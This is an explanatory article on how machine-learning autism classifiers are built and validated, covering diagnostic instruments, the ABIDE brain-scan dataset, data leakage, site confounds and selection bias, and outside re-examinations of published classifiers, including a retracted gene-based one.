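# Testing machine-learning autism classifiers on independent cohorts

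## How an autism classifier is built and tested

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that affects social communication and involves restricted or repetitive behaviour. Fan, Wang and Miao (2026), in *Autism*, cite estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide and 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds are autistic. An autism classifier is a model that uses data such as a brain scan, a voice recording or a questionnaire to classify a person as autistic or not autistic. Researchers train it on data from people whose diagnosis they already know, then measure how often it correctly classifies people outside the training data. How informative that result is depends largely on who the people in the test are.

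### How clinicians diagnose autism

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour. Many use the criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Harvard's *The Formal Diagnostic Criteria for Autism* (2023) reprints these criteria. A person must have lasting difficulties in all three areas of social communication: back-and-forth exchange, nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and relationships. They must also show at least two of four patterns: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sounds, textures and other sensations. The signs must go back to early development, cause significant impairment, and not be better explained by intellectual disability.

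Applying such criteria takes judgement, which two instruments help to structure. In the ADOS-2 (Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Second Edition), a trained examiner sets tasks suited to the person's age and language and scores the person's behaviour. The total score places the person in one of three bands: autism, autism spectrum or non-spectrum. The ADI-R (Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised) is a long interview with a parent or other caregiver about the person's early development and current behaviour. Neither instrument is enough for a diagnosis on its own, so an experienced clinician weighs the results with everything else known about the person. This "best-estimate" diagnosis is the usual reference standard, the diagnosis against which researchers score a classifier.

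*Sensitivity and Specificity of Common Autism Diagnostic Instruments for Early School-Aged Children* (Golden, Sideridis and colleagues, 2026) compared each instrument's results with a psychologist's diagnosis in 213 children aged five to seven. With its broader cutoff, the ADOS-2 identified 96.2 percent of the children the psychologist diagnosed as autistic and classified 97.5 percent of the rest as not autistic. For the ADI-R, the figures were 78.6 and 83.5 percent. These figures probably overstate the instruments' accuracy, because the psychologist had the results of both when making the diagnosis.

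*Behavioral Assessment Reliability in Clinical Phenotyping and Biomarker Research for Autism*, a comparison across several datasets, also found that the two instruments agree only moderately with each other, so the labels that classifiers learn from contain some error. A team that relies on the ADOS-2 alone will also select a somewhat different autistic group from a team that requires a positive result on both instruments.

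### Why no biological test has replaced the clinician

There is no blood test or other medical test for autism, according to CDC's *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Researchers have found many average differences between autistic and non-autistic people, but the two groups overlap heavily on those measures. Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, described the overlap using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Taking a representative meta-analysis for each area of autism research, they found a *d* of 0.21 for brain anatomy, 0.36 for electrical brain responses, 0.5 for eye tracking and up to 1.1 for tests of inferring what other people think. A test that is right for 80 percent of each group needs a *d* of 1.66.

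If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the cutoff is halfway between the averages, the share of each group on the correct side of the cutoff is Φ(*d*/2). Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. A *d* of 1.66 gives 80 percent. Eye tracking, with a *d* of 0.5, gives 60 percent, and brain anatomy gives 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

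Genetics has not solved this problem. Fan and colleagues put the heritability of autism at 70 to 90 percent, but the effect is spread across hundreds of risk genes. One company, LinusBio, sells a biochemical test that uses a strand of hair, but it can only help to rule autism out. The US Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed the test when Fierce Biotech published *LinusBio to launch autism diagnostic aid*.

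The main hope behind classifiers is that many weak measures combined may separate two groups better than any one of them alone. Onyango, Wanjiku and Oketch (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection*, judged 237 reports eligible for their review of classifiers for children. The reports' data include questionnaires, home videos, speech, eye tracking, electrical brain recordings, MRI scans and readings from wearable sensors. Other teams have tried genes and photographs of faces or eyes.

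### ABIDE, the common pool of brain scans

Brain-scan classifiers for autism mostly learn from one public collection of scans, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE). In *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, a 2021 review, 18 of the 22 deep-learning studies of autism used it. Single laboratories rarely scan enough autistic people to study a condition that varies so much, so ABIDE's contributors pooled their existing scans and opened them to anyone doing non-commercial research. They wanted samples large enough to make discoveries and check them on other people.

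The first release, in August 2012, holds 1,112 people from 17 institutions, 539 of them autistic, according to ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I*. Some institutions supplied more than one collection, which is why researchers often count 20 sites. Di Martino, O’Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism*, describe the second release, with 1,044 new people from 16 institutions, 487 of them autistic, for a combined total of 2,156. (ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange II* gives a higher count for the second release, 1,114 datasets.)

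The contributors did not follow a common protocol. Participants at the California Institute of Technology lay with their eyes closed. Those at Carnegie Mellon did the same with the room lights off, and some may have fallen asleep. Children at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore looked at a crosshair on a screen. Diagnostic criteria also varied. Kennedy Krieger required children to pass the cutoffs on both instruments, while Caltech admitted two people who fell a point short on one part of the ADI-R. In the second release, 97 percent of participants with and without autism had an IQ above 80, although autism and intellectual disability often occur together. The scans therefore provide few training examples from a large part of the autistic population.

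### One classifier from recruitment to score

In *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025) trained five kinds of model on ABIDE under the same conditions. The simplest of these is a good example of how a classifier is built and tested.

Dong and colleagues began with 870 people from the first ABIDE release, 403 autistic and 467 not, after dropping scans with incomplete coverage or other faults. The contributing sites had already recruited and diagnosed everyone, so each person had a label. The scans were resting-state functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen across the brain while a person lies still. Dong and colleagues averaged the signal within each of 200 brain regions and calculated how closely the signals in every pair of regions rose and fell together. This gave 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 numbers per person, which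 are the features, the measurements from which the model learns.

With 19,900 features and fewer than a thousand people, a model can easily find patterns that arise purely by chance. Dong and colleagues therefore cut the list to 4,000 by recursive feature elimination. This procedure uses a simple linear model to weight all the connections, discards those that contribute least, and repeats. They then trained a support vector machine, a model that separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them.

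The classifier was scored with five-fold cross-validation (*k*-fold in general, for *k* groups). The 870 people were divided into five groups, each with the same mix of diagnoses and sites. In each round, the model was trained on three groups, and its settings were chosen using a fourth, the validation set. It was then scored on the fifth, the test set, which was not used in either earlier step. Each person was in the test set once over the five rounds, and the final result was the average of the five scores.

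Dong and colleagues repeated the selection of connections within every round, so the people in the test group did not influence which connections the model used. They settled on 4,000 connections by comparing cross-validated accuracy in the same dataset, so the test group's diagnoses may have slightly influenced that number. Choosing one number this way is unlikely to have raised the measured accuracy much.

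The support vector machine classified about 70 percent of cases correctly. The best of the more complex neural networks reached 72.2 percent, but the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

### Measuring performance

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 autistic people and 80 of 100 non-autistic people. A confusion table lists the four possible outcomes.

| | Test flags as autistic | Test clears | Total |
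|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not autistic | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of autistic people whom the test flags, here 90 percent. Specificity is the share of non-autistic people whom it clears, here 80 percent. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (90 + 80) / 200, or 85 percent. (Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are in fact autistic, also depends on how common autism is among the people tested.)

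Calling everybody in Dong and colleagues' sample non-autistic would be right 54 percent of the time, so 70 percent accuracy is a gain of 16 points, not the 20 it would be over a 50 percent baseline. Accuracy can also hide a gap between sensitivity and specificity. *An Autoencoder-Based Deep Learning Classifier for Efficient Diagnosis of Autism* describes an earlier ABIDE classifier with 70 percent accuracy, 74 percent sensitivity and 63 percent specificity, so it wrongly flagged more than a third of the non-autistic people.

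Most classifiers produce a graded score, and researchers choose the cutoff above which the test flags a person. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen autistic person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic person, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

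The AUROC can be calculated from the table above. Its 200 people form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic person. The test ranks 90 × 80 = 7,200 pairs correctly, flagging the autistic person and clearing the other. It ranks 10 × 20 = 200 pairs the wrong way round, and the remaining 2,600 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (7,200 + 1,300) / 10,000 = 0.85. A graded score would break the ties and usually give a somewhat higher AUROC. Dong and colleagues' support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.77.

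### Four ways a score can mislead

*Overfitting* is learning chance features of the training data that do not recur in new people. Similarly, a suit cut to fit the way a customer happens to slouch one afternoon will fit nobody else, and may not fit that customer the next day.

*Leakage* means that information about the test people or their labels reaches the model before or during testing. The model can then score well without having learned to recognize autism. The second release of ABIDE includes repeat scans of 38 people from the first, so a researcher who pools the two releases without removing the repeats may train and test a model on the same people.

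A *confounder* is something other than autism that differs between the autistic and non-autistic groups. A model can use it to tell the groups apart without detecting autism.

A *site effect* is a difference in data caused by the recording location or equipment. For example, two bathroom scales can give weights a kilogram apart for the same person. This error doesn't affect comparisons between people weighed on the same scale, but it distorts a comparison of men and women if most of the men were weighed on one scale and most of the women on the other.

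In that last case the site effect is a confounder, and the same thing can happen in ABIDE. Among Dong and colleagues' participants, 43 of the 67 people from the University of Utah were autistic, compared with 8 of the 27 from San Diego State University. A model that recognised only each person's site and guessed the more common group there would be right for 501 of the 870 people, or 58 percent. That is four points above the baseline, with no information about autism.

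### From a random split to the clinic

Researchers can test a classifier in stages, using people who differ more and more from those in the training data. Each stage can reveal a kind of failure that the previous one could not.

The weakest test is a random split of one dataset, which cross-validation repeats with different splits. It can reveal overfitting, because a model that has only memorised chance patterns in its training data will do badly on the held-back people, provided that no information about them leaked into training. The test changes only the people. Dong and colleagues spread every site across all five groups, so their 70 percent estimates performance on new people from the same 20 sites, scanned on the same scanners and diagnosed by the same teams.

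In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers train a model on all sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each site. The model therefore can't use learned quirks of the test site's scanner or its proportion of autistic participants. The results can be noisy, since sites in Dong and colleagues' sample ranged from 172 people down to 11, and with 11 people a single extra mistake lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points. Researchers have also usually seen the pooled data from all sites while designing the model, so their choices may still favour that data.

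External validation tests a finished classifier on an independent cohort. A cohort is the people recruited for a study under one set of rules, along with their data. Researchers fix the model, including its cutoff, and then apply it to a cohort that someone else recruited and diagnosed under different rules. If performance falls, the cause may be a difference in age, IQ, or who counts as autistic. Onyango and colleagues describe a model using 28 items of medical and background information, whose AUROC was 0.895 in development and 0.790 in independent validation. The cutoff can also fail on its own. If everyone in the new cohort scores a little higher, the test flags too many people even though it ranks them as well as before. ABIDE's second release is only partly independent of the first, because nine of its 16 institutions contributed to both.

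The most demanding test is a prospective study in the intended patients. Researchers enrol people as they arrive for assessment, run the finished classifier, and compare its output with a diagnosis that clinicians reach without seeing that output. This changes the comparison group. Nearly all the controls in ABIDE's second release had no history of any major neurodevelopmental disorder, and Kennedy Krieger excluded control children with almost any psychiatric diagnosis. A clinic sees few such people, because its non-autistic patients are there after somebody was worried about them, often for language delay, attention problems or intellectual disability. A model that has learned to tell autistic children from children without such problems may flag many of these patients as well. Practical failures also start to affect the results, such as when a child will not lie still in a scanner or a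 home video is too dark to use.

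## How accuracy inside one dataset becomes too high, in theory and simulation

Most published accuracies for autism classifiers come from splitting a single dataset. Such an accuracy can be too high because chance patterns among the test people influenced the model or which result the researchers reported. It can also be accurate for that dataset but not for others, because its autistic and non-autistic people differ in some way that would not hold elsewhere. Simulations help separate these causes because researchers who generate their own data know the right answer. When every feature is a random number and the two groups are equal in size, no classifier can average better than 50 percent on new people, so a testing method that gives a higher average is faulty.

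### Fitting noise when features outnumber people

A linear classifier gives each person the score

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

and flags anyone who scores above zero. The x's are the person's p features. Training sets the p weights and the constant b, so there are p + 1 numbers to adjust. Now label each of n people +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and look for weights that make every person's score equal their label. That gives n equations in p + 1 unknowns. Unless one person's measurements happen to be an exact mixture of other people's, the equations have a solution whenever p + 1 is at least n. So once there are at least n − 1 features, a linear rule can reproduce any labelling of its training set, meaningful or not.

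With enough features, a linear rule can fit even random labels perfectly. Three people measured on two features form a triangle on a graph, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two. With a fourth person, a line can produce only 14 of the 16 possible labellings. In general, for n people and p features, a linear rule can produce 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p)] labellings, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. This is exactly half of all labellings when n = 2(p + 1). If researchers measured 29 meaningless features in 60 people, there would therefore be an even chance that a linear rule could fit a random labelling perfectly. For the 870 people in Dong and colleagues' sample, 869 features would guarantee a perfect fit, and the scans provided 19,900.

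A perfect score on the training set is no evidence that a model has learned anything about autism. Test accuracy becomes too high when the people used for testing were also used for training. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, using ten simulated people and two random features. Over 1,000 random datasets, a support vector machine trained on all ten people and tested on two of them averaged 81 percent accuracy, while one trained on eight people and tested on the other two averaged 50 percent. Two features were enough to produce this gap because this kind of support vector machine can draw a curved boundary.

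The same happens with real scans. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on half of 871 people from ABIDE. It was 30.5 percentage points more accurate on those people than on the other half. Using only its output probabilities, the researchers could tell who had been in the training half with an AUROC of 0.710. The network's AUROC for autism in people it had not trained on was 0.610.

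### Choosing features before the split

Researchers who start with thousands of features usually discard most of them before training. If they use everyone's diagnosis to choose which features to keep, and only then split the data, the diagnoses of people in the test set have already influenced the model. Cross-validating the later steps does not remove that influence.

A simulation in a standard statistics textbook, which the lecture slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* repeat in outline, shows how much cross-validation can overstate accuracy. It has 50 simulated people in two equal groups and 5,000 features, all random numbers unrelated to the groups. The simulation first selects the 100 features that correlate most strongly with group membership across all 50 people. It then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test person the label of the most similar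 training person. Over 50 repetitions, the average cross-validated error was 3 percent, although the true error rate was 50 percent.

The result is so extreme because chance correlations combine across features. With 50 people, the correlation between a random feature and the group labels is typically about 1/√49, or 0.14, away from zero. Among 5,000 such features, the top 100 will have correlations of about 0.3 or more by chance. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.63. If the features are independent, m of them with the same *d* have a combined *d* of *d*√m. For 100 features this is 6.3, which gives an accuracy of Φ(6.3/2), or over 99.9 percent.

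This luck extends to the test people because they were among the 50 used to choose the features. In the textbook's example, features chosen using all 50 people had an average correlation of 0.28 with the labels of ten people set aside afterwards. When the features were chosen without those ten people, the average was about zero.

Ambroise and McLachlan found a similar result in 2002 in gene datasets with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 features each. According to *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, cross-validation after feature selection gave an error rate close to zero, but the rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples held out of the whole process. In the case with the most features per sample, cross-validation still gave an error of zero after the labels were scrambled.

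Preparing the data without using the diagnoses is much less dangerous. The textbook allows researchers to keep, for example, the 1,000 most variable features before splitting. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes the common belief that such steps are safe, but measured effects have been small. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran nine experiments with such steps, including rescaling each feature using everyone's data, and none raised the AUROC by as much as 0.005. In a kidney-disease dataset, *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) found that accuracy changed by less than 0.006, though this was enough to change which model ranked first.

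Vabalas and colleagues measured how the error from choosing features too early depends on sample size. They generated 50 random features for between 20 and 1,000 simulated people, picked the most promising ones, tuned the model's settings, and repeated this 50 times at each sample size. When selection and tuning used everyone's data, accuracy was far above 50 percent in small samples and remained above it with 1,000 people. When the test people played no part in either step, accuracy differed from 50 percent at only 3.5 percent of the sample sizes, about as often as chance would produce. (Vabalas and colleagues call the faulty procedure "K-fold CV". Cross-validation that repeats the selection in every round, as Dong and colleagues' did, does not have this fault.)

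Vabalas and colleagues also tested feature selection and tuning separately. Choosing features on everyone's data inflated accuracy at every sample size. Tuning on everyone's data, but choosing features without the test data, inflated it much less. In that case, the support vector machine scored significantly above chance at 56 percent of the sample sizes, and logistic regression, a simpler linear method, at only one size. Inflation also grew with the number of features per person. They acknowledge that the balance between the two effects might differ in a study that relies less on feature selection, because their models cut 50 features to about ten.

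In a further simulation, the groups did differ, with a true *d* of 0.5 in 10 of the 50 features. The combined *d* is 0.5 × √10, or 1.58, so the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.79), about 79 percent. When the test people were kept separate, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77 percent, close to that maximum. The faulty procedure gave higher scores throughout, and with fewer than 60 people it often gave 100 percent, which on these data can only result from error or chance.

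### How much each kind of leakage adds

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the effect of leakage by introducing it on purpose. They used resting-state brain scans from four large datasets, each with about 400 to 8,000 young people. Their models predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test, so the findings apply to autism only by analogy. They measured performance as the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for one dataset, the Human Connectome Project Development study.

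| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change from choosing features on everyone's data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change from duplicating 20 percent of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change from splitting families between training and test | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change from adjusting for covariates on everyone's data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

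Choosing features using every participant's data made a model with no ability to predict attention problems appear moderately good. It hardly changed the accuracy of age predictions, which was already high. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model with little real signal to learn relies on the leaked information instead. Vabalas and colleagues also found less inflation when their groups truly differed. Brain-scan classifiers for autism probably resemble the attention and reasoning models more than the age model, since the average brain differences between autistic and non-autistic people are small.

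Some leaks mattered little. Having relatives in both the training and test sets had almost no effect in the full datasets, where most participants had no family member. Even in a set of only twins, it raised the correlation by just 0.02 to 0.04. Adjusting for site differences across the whole dataset changed the correlation by 0.01 at most. Covariate adjustment removes the influence of variables such as age or sex, and doing it the wrong way made models look worse than they were. However, these datasets were well harmonised, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expected a site leak to have a large effect if all the patients came from one site and all the controls from another.

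Ubaida and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of site adjustment in ABIDE. When the adjustment used the test site's own scans (without their diagnoses), the AUROC was 0.031 higher for one model and 0.024 higher for a combination of models than when it excluded that site. Their neural network did not improve. Part of the difference may arise because the stricter comparison left the test site unadjusted.

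Duplicated people are a particular risk when each person supplies many recordings. Researchers who record brain waves often cut one session into hundreds of short segments, and if they assign these to training and test sets at random, the same person appears in both. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that segments can carry a person's own spectral signature, which a model can use to identify the person and reproduce their label from the training data. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, a review of autism classifiers that use brain waves or optical measurements of blood flow in the brain, found several studies that split their data this way. A Parkinson's disease paper, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), cites earlier work showing that splitting by recording overestimates accuracy on new people.

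Roth's experiments cover far more datasets (2,047), but none contains brain scans. Choosing features using all the data made a negligible difference in most datasets, but raised the AUROC by an average of 0.018 in the 49 with more than one feature for every ten rows. These results are compatible with the much larger effects above because Roth's median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features, whereas Dong and colleagues began with about 23 features for every person.

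### The uncertainty in a score from 60 people

Suppose a finished classifier is right for 57 of 60 new people, or 95 percent. Another 60 people from the same population would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 57 right out of 60, p is 0.95, n is 60 and z is 1.96, which gives a 95 percent interval of 86 to 98 percent. At the lower end, the error rate is 14 percent, nearly three times the observed 5 percent. With 570 right out of 600, the interval narrows to between 93 and 96 percent.

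Sensitivity and specificity are even less certain, because each is calculated from only part of the sample. If 30 of the 60 people are autistic and the test flags 28 of them, its sensitivity is 93 percent, with an interval from 79 to 98 percent. Cognitive and brain-imaging studies of autism typically have 15 to 30 people per group, according to Loth and colleagues.

The Wilson interval applies to one finished model tested on a separate set of people. Uncertainty is harder to judge in cross-validation, because models from different rounds share most of their training data and their scores are not independent. Researchers commonly calculate an interval from the variation between rounds as if the scores were independent. Roth found that such intervals, nominally 95 percent, contained the target value only 55 percent of the time. For brain imaging, Roth cites a 2018 estimate by Varoquaux that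 the error with 100 people is about ten percentage points either way, roughly what the binomial formula gives for a classifier near chance.

Random error of this kind is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but it makes published accuracies too high when researchers choose which scores to report.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

If 100 models that are no better than a coin toss are all tested on the same 60 people, half of them autistic, each model's accuracy varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.25/60), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model will score about 50 + 2.5 × 6.5, or 66 percent. The table shows how the best score changes with the number of people and the number of models tried.

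| People tested | Expected best of 10 useless models | Expected best of 100 useless models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 77% |
| 60 | 60% | 66% |
| 200 | 55% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 54% |

Picking the best of many models also inflates accuracy when the models have some real ability. If 100 models each had a true accuracy of 70 percent, the best of them would score about 84 percent on 60 people. In practice, variations on one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 attempts by one team inflate the best score less than 100 independent attempts would, and less than the table shows. The same inflation can occur across teams. If 20 groups each try one model and only the most successful publishes, the published score is the best of 20.

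Roth measured this effect on real data. Trying several model configurations and keeping the one with the best test score raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average, and raised it in 92 percent of datasets. Training the same model with ten random seeds, which fix its random choices, and reporting the best score added 0.045. Using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008. Roth attributes about 90 percent of the gain from such choices to noise. The gain from picking a seed disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows, but few autism studies are close to that size.

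These gains are much smaller than the 16 points in the coin-toss example, largely because Roth's datasets include far more than 60 people. Models that already do well also have less room for inflation, but it can still happen. In the kidney-disease study, where accuracy was already close to perfect, choosing the model by its score on the held-out patients would have produced a perfect result.

### Sample size and reported accuracy in autism research

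If these mechanisms affect published work, small studies should report higher accuracies than large ones. Vabalas and colleagues checked this by collecting 55 studies, up to April 2019, that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. Reported accuracy fell as samples grew, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size, so sample size accounted for 49 percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was −0.64 in the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 in nine studies of other kinds of data. It was −0.61 in the five movement-tracking studies, which could easily be chance with so few studies.

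Accuracy should rise with sample size, because more training data usually helps a classifier. Vabalas and colleagues conclude that faulty validation is a likely cause of the opposite pattern, and their simulations show that it is enough to produce it. Combrisson and Jerbi had attributed the pattern to small samples themselves, based on an earlier simulation. Vabalas and colleagues' results count against this, since accuracy on properly separated test data averaged 50 percent whatever the sample size.

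However, the survey can't show how much each cause contributes. Selective publication would produce the same correlation even without leakage, because small samples give more scattered scores and the high ones are more likely to be published. Loth and colleagues make a similar point about average group differences, which a whole field can overestimate when studies are small and failures go unpublished. Small studies may also recruit more uniform groups at a single site, which would make their participants easier to classify. The reported accuracy would then be correct for those participants but misleading about anyone else.

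### Sites that stand in for diagnosis

Suppose a dataset combines two sites with 100 people each. At site A, a specialist autism clinic, 90 are autistic. At site B, a general research centre, 10 are. Each site's scanner leaves slightly different traces in the images. A model that detects only the scanner, and labels everyone from site A autistic and everyone from site B non-autistic, is right for 90 people at each site. Its accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are all 90 percent.

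Careful cross-validation would not lower this figure, because every random split puts people from each site in both the training and test sets. A larger sample from the same two sites would only make the researchers more confident in the figure.

At a third site with equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic people, the scanner gives no information about diagnosis, so expected accuracy is 50 percent regardless of how the model responds to the new scanner's traces. Leaving out one of the original sites would show the problem even more clearly. A model trained only on site A would learn only that most people there are autistic, so it would classify everyone at site B as autistic and be right for 10 of the 100.

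Real pooled datasets are less extreme than this. In ABIDE, as calculated earlier, knowing only the site would raise accuracy from 54 to 58 percent. But site is one of several confounders. Ubaida and colleagues trained a model on ABIDE participants' age, sex, IQ scores, handedness, head movement and whether their eyes were open, without any brain data. It reached an AUROC of 0.615 on sites left out of training, compared with 0.679 for a support vector machine using the scans. A brain-scan classifier may therefore be learning partly from differences in how much the two groups moved, or in whom the sites recruited.

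### Clear cases and healthy controls

The way participants are selected can also make the task too easy. Researchers often recruit autistic people with a firm diagnosis and healthy controls like ABIDE's, so both groups leave out the people a clinician would find hardest to diagnose.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Healthy volunteers average 0 and clear autistic cases average 2. With a cutoff at 1, the test is right for Φ(1), or 84 percent, of each group, and its AUROC is 0.92. In a clinic, the autistic patients include milder or less typical cases and average 1.5, while the non-autistic patients have other difficulties and average 0.5. The same cutoff is now right for Φ(0.5), or 69 percent, of each group, and the AUROC is 0.76. The drop comes from the change in the people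 tested, and it would occur even if the model had been trained properly and its accuracy in the original groups estimated perfectly.

Splitting the original dataset cannot reveal this loss, because everyone in the training and test sets met the same entry requirements. Leave-one-site-out testing cannot reveal it either if every site recruited in the same way.

Recruitment can also raise accuracy by reducing the variation within each group, even if the group averages stay the same. Loth and colleagues give the example of controls drawn from university students, whose scores may vary less than those of the general population. Suppose two groups have averages one point apart and a standard deviation of 1 each. A cutoff halfway between the averages is right for 69 percent of people. If selective recruitment reduces both standard deviations to 0.7, *d* rises from 1 to 1.43 and the same cutoff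 is right for 76 percent.

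## Published classifiers re-examined by other researchers

Simulations show how a classifier's reported accuracy can be too high, but checking whether this happened in a particular paper requires examining its code, data or method. Outside researchers have done this for a gene classifier, shortened versions of the two standard diagnostic instruments, and a blood test. The results ranged from a retraction over a coding mistake to a dispute over model selection in which neither side conceded.

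### A gene classifier tested on its own training set

In 2021, Wang and Avillach reported that a neural network could identify autistic people from common genetic variants with 88 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.955. Their data came from the Simons Simplex Collection, which covers about 2,600 families with one autistic child, unaffected parents and at least one unaffected sibling. They had genetic sequences for 3,931 people, 2,249 of them autistic. They ranked 153,347 common variants by how strongly each was associated with diagnosis, and trained the network on the top 100. According to their methods section, they randomly assigned 80 percent of the people to the training set and the other 20 percent to the test set, with no overlap.

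Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”*, re-ran the analysis. The original paper did not link to its code, but they found code in Wang's public repository that matched its results and figures. That code used different indexing methods to select rows from the table of people for the training and test sets.

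Such a mismatch can make the training and test sets overlap. Suppose a program shuffles the row numbers of a table of ten people into the order 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 10, 5, 3, 8, 6 and takes the first eight as the training set. The test set should be the last two, rows 8 and 6. If the code instead takes the last two rows of the original table, 9 and 10, both are already in the training set, and rows 8 and 6 are in neither set. Each line of code looks reasonable on its own, both sets have the right size, and the program runs without an error message.

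Miller and colleagues could not recreate the original split because the code did not set a random seed, so they ran the code 100 times. On average, 80 percent of the test people were also in the training set, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. This result fits a test set of 787 people picked independently of the training set. The shuffle puts 80 percent of all rows into the training set, so the overlap would then average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

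With the split corrected, the AUROC was 0.61 and the accuracy 60 percent. These figures imply that the original network had largely memorised its training set. If it was right for 60 percent of the new people and 88 percent of the whole test set, it must have been right for about 95 percent of the people it had already seen (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88). An accuracy of 60 percent is also close to useless here, because calling everybody autistic would have been right for 57 percent of the people in the data.

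Even the corrected score may be slightly too high. Miller and colleagues kept the 100 variants that Wang and Avillach had selected, so many people in the new test sets had probably influenced that selection. The network may also have scored higher by detecting people's sex. The selected variants were concentrated on the X chromosome, which Wang and Avillach took as a sign that autism is linked to sex. But men usually have one X chromosome and women two, so variants there can reveal a person's sex even if they are unrelated to autism. If four in five of the autistic people were male, the ratio Wang and Avillach cite, and half of the others were, a rule that called every male autistic would be right for about 67 percent of the sample, which is better than the corrected network.

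In the original paper, Wang and Avillach also trained the network on 100 random variants. It still reached an AUROC of 0.67 and an accuracy of 69 percent, better than the corrected scores for the selected variants. This was a warning sign, because random variants should reveal little about autism. But 100 of them are enough to tell one person from another, which is all a network needs when most of the test people are also in its training set. Wang and Avillach interpreted the fall from 0.955 to 0.67 as evidence that their selected variants mattered.

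Miller and colleagues submitted their letter in September 2024, and the journal published it on 6 May 2025 together with a retraction of the paper. JMIR Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2025) cites analytical errors and results that could not be reproduced, and the publisher confirmed both in its own investigation. Wang and Avillach neither agreed nor disagreed with the decision, and the corresponding author did not reply to the letter. The retraction came four years after the paper was published, and Miller and colleagues describe its classifier as the field's exemplar during that time. In *A deep learning model for prediction of autism status using whole-exome sequencing*, Wu, Morrow and Gamsiz Uzun (2024) tested a later gene classifier on an independent dataset and reported only modest performance.

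### Two diagnostic instruments cut to a few items

The ADI-R interview has 93 questions and can take two and a half hours. Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, looked for a few questions that would give the same result. They used the answers for 891 people whom the ADI-R classed as autistic and 75 whom it did not, from the Autism Genetic Resource Exchange (AGRE), a collection of families with at least one autistic child. They compared 15 algorithms by cross-validation. The best, a decision tree, used seven questions and misclassified one of the 966 people, an accuracy of 99.9 percent. In a companion study the same year, Wall's group cut Module 1 of the ADOS, the version for children with little or no speech, from 29 items to eight. They reported nearly 100 percent accuracy on 612 autistic children and 15 controls.

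Wall and colleagues then applied the seven-question ADI-R decision tree to two other collections, with 1,976 autistic people and 17 others. The tree identified 1,975 of the autistic people but correctly classified only 9 of the 17 others, a specificity of 53 percent (95 percent interval, 31 to 74 percent). Its accuracy was still 99.5 percent, but accuracy is a poor measure for such data because almost everyone was autistic.

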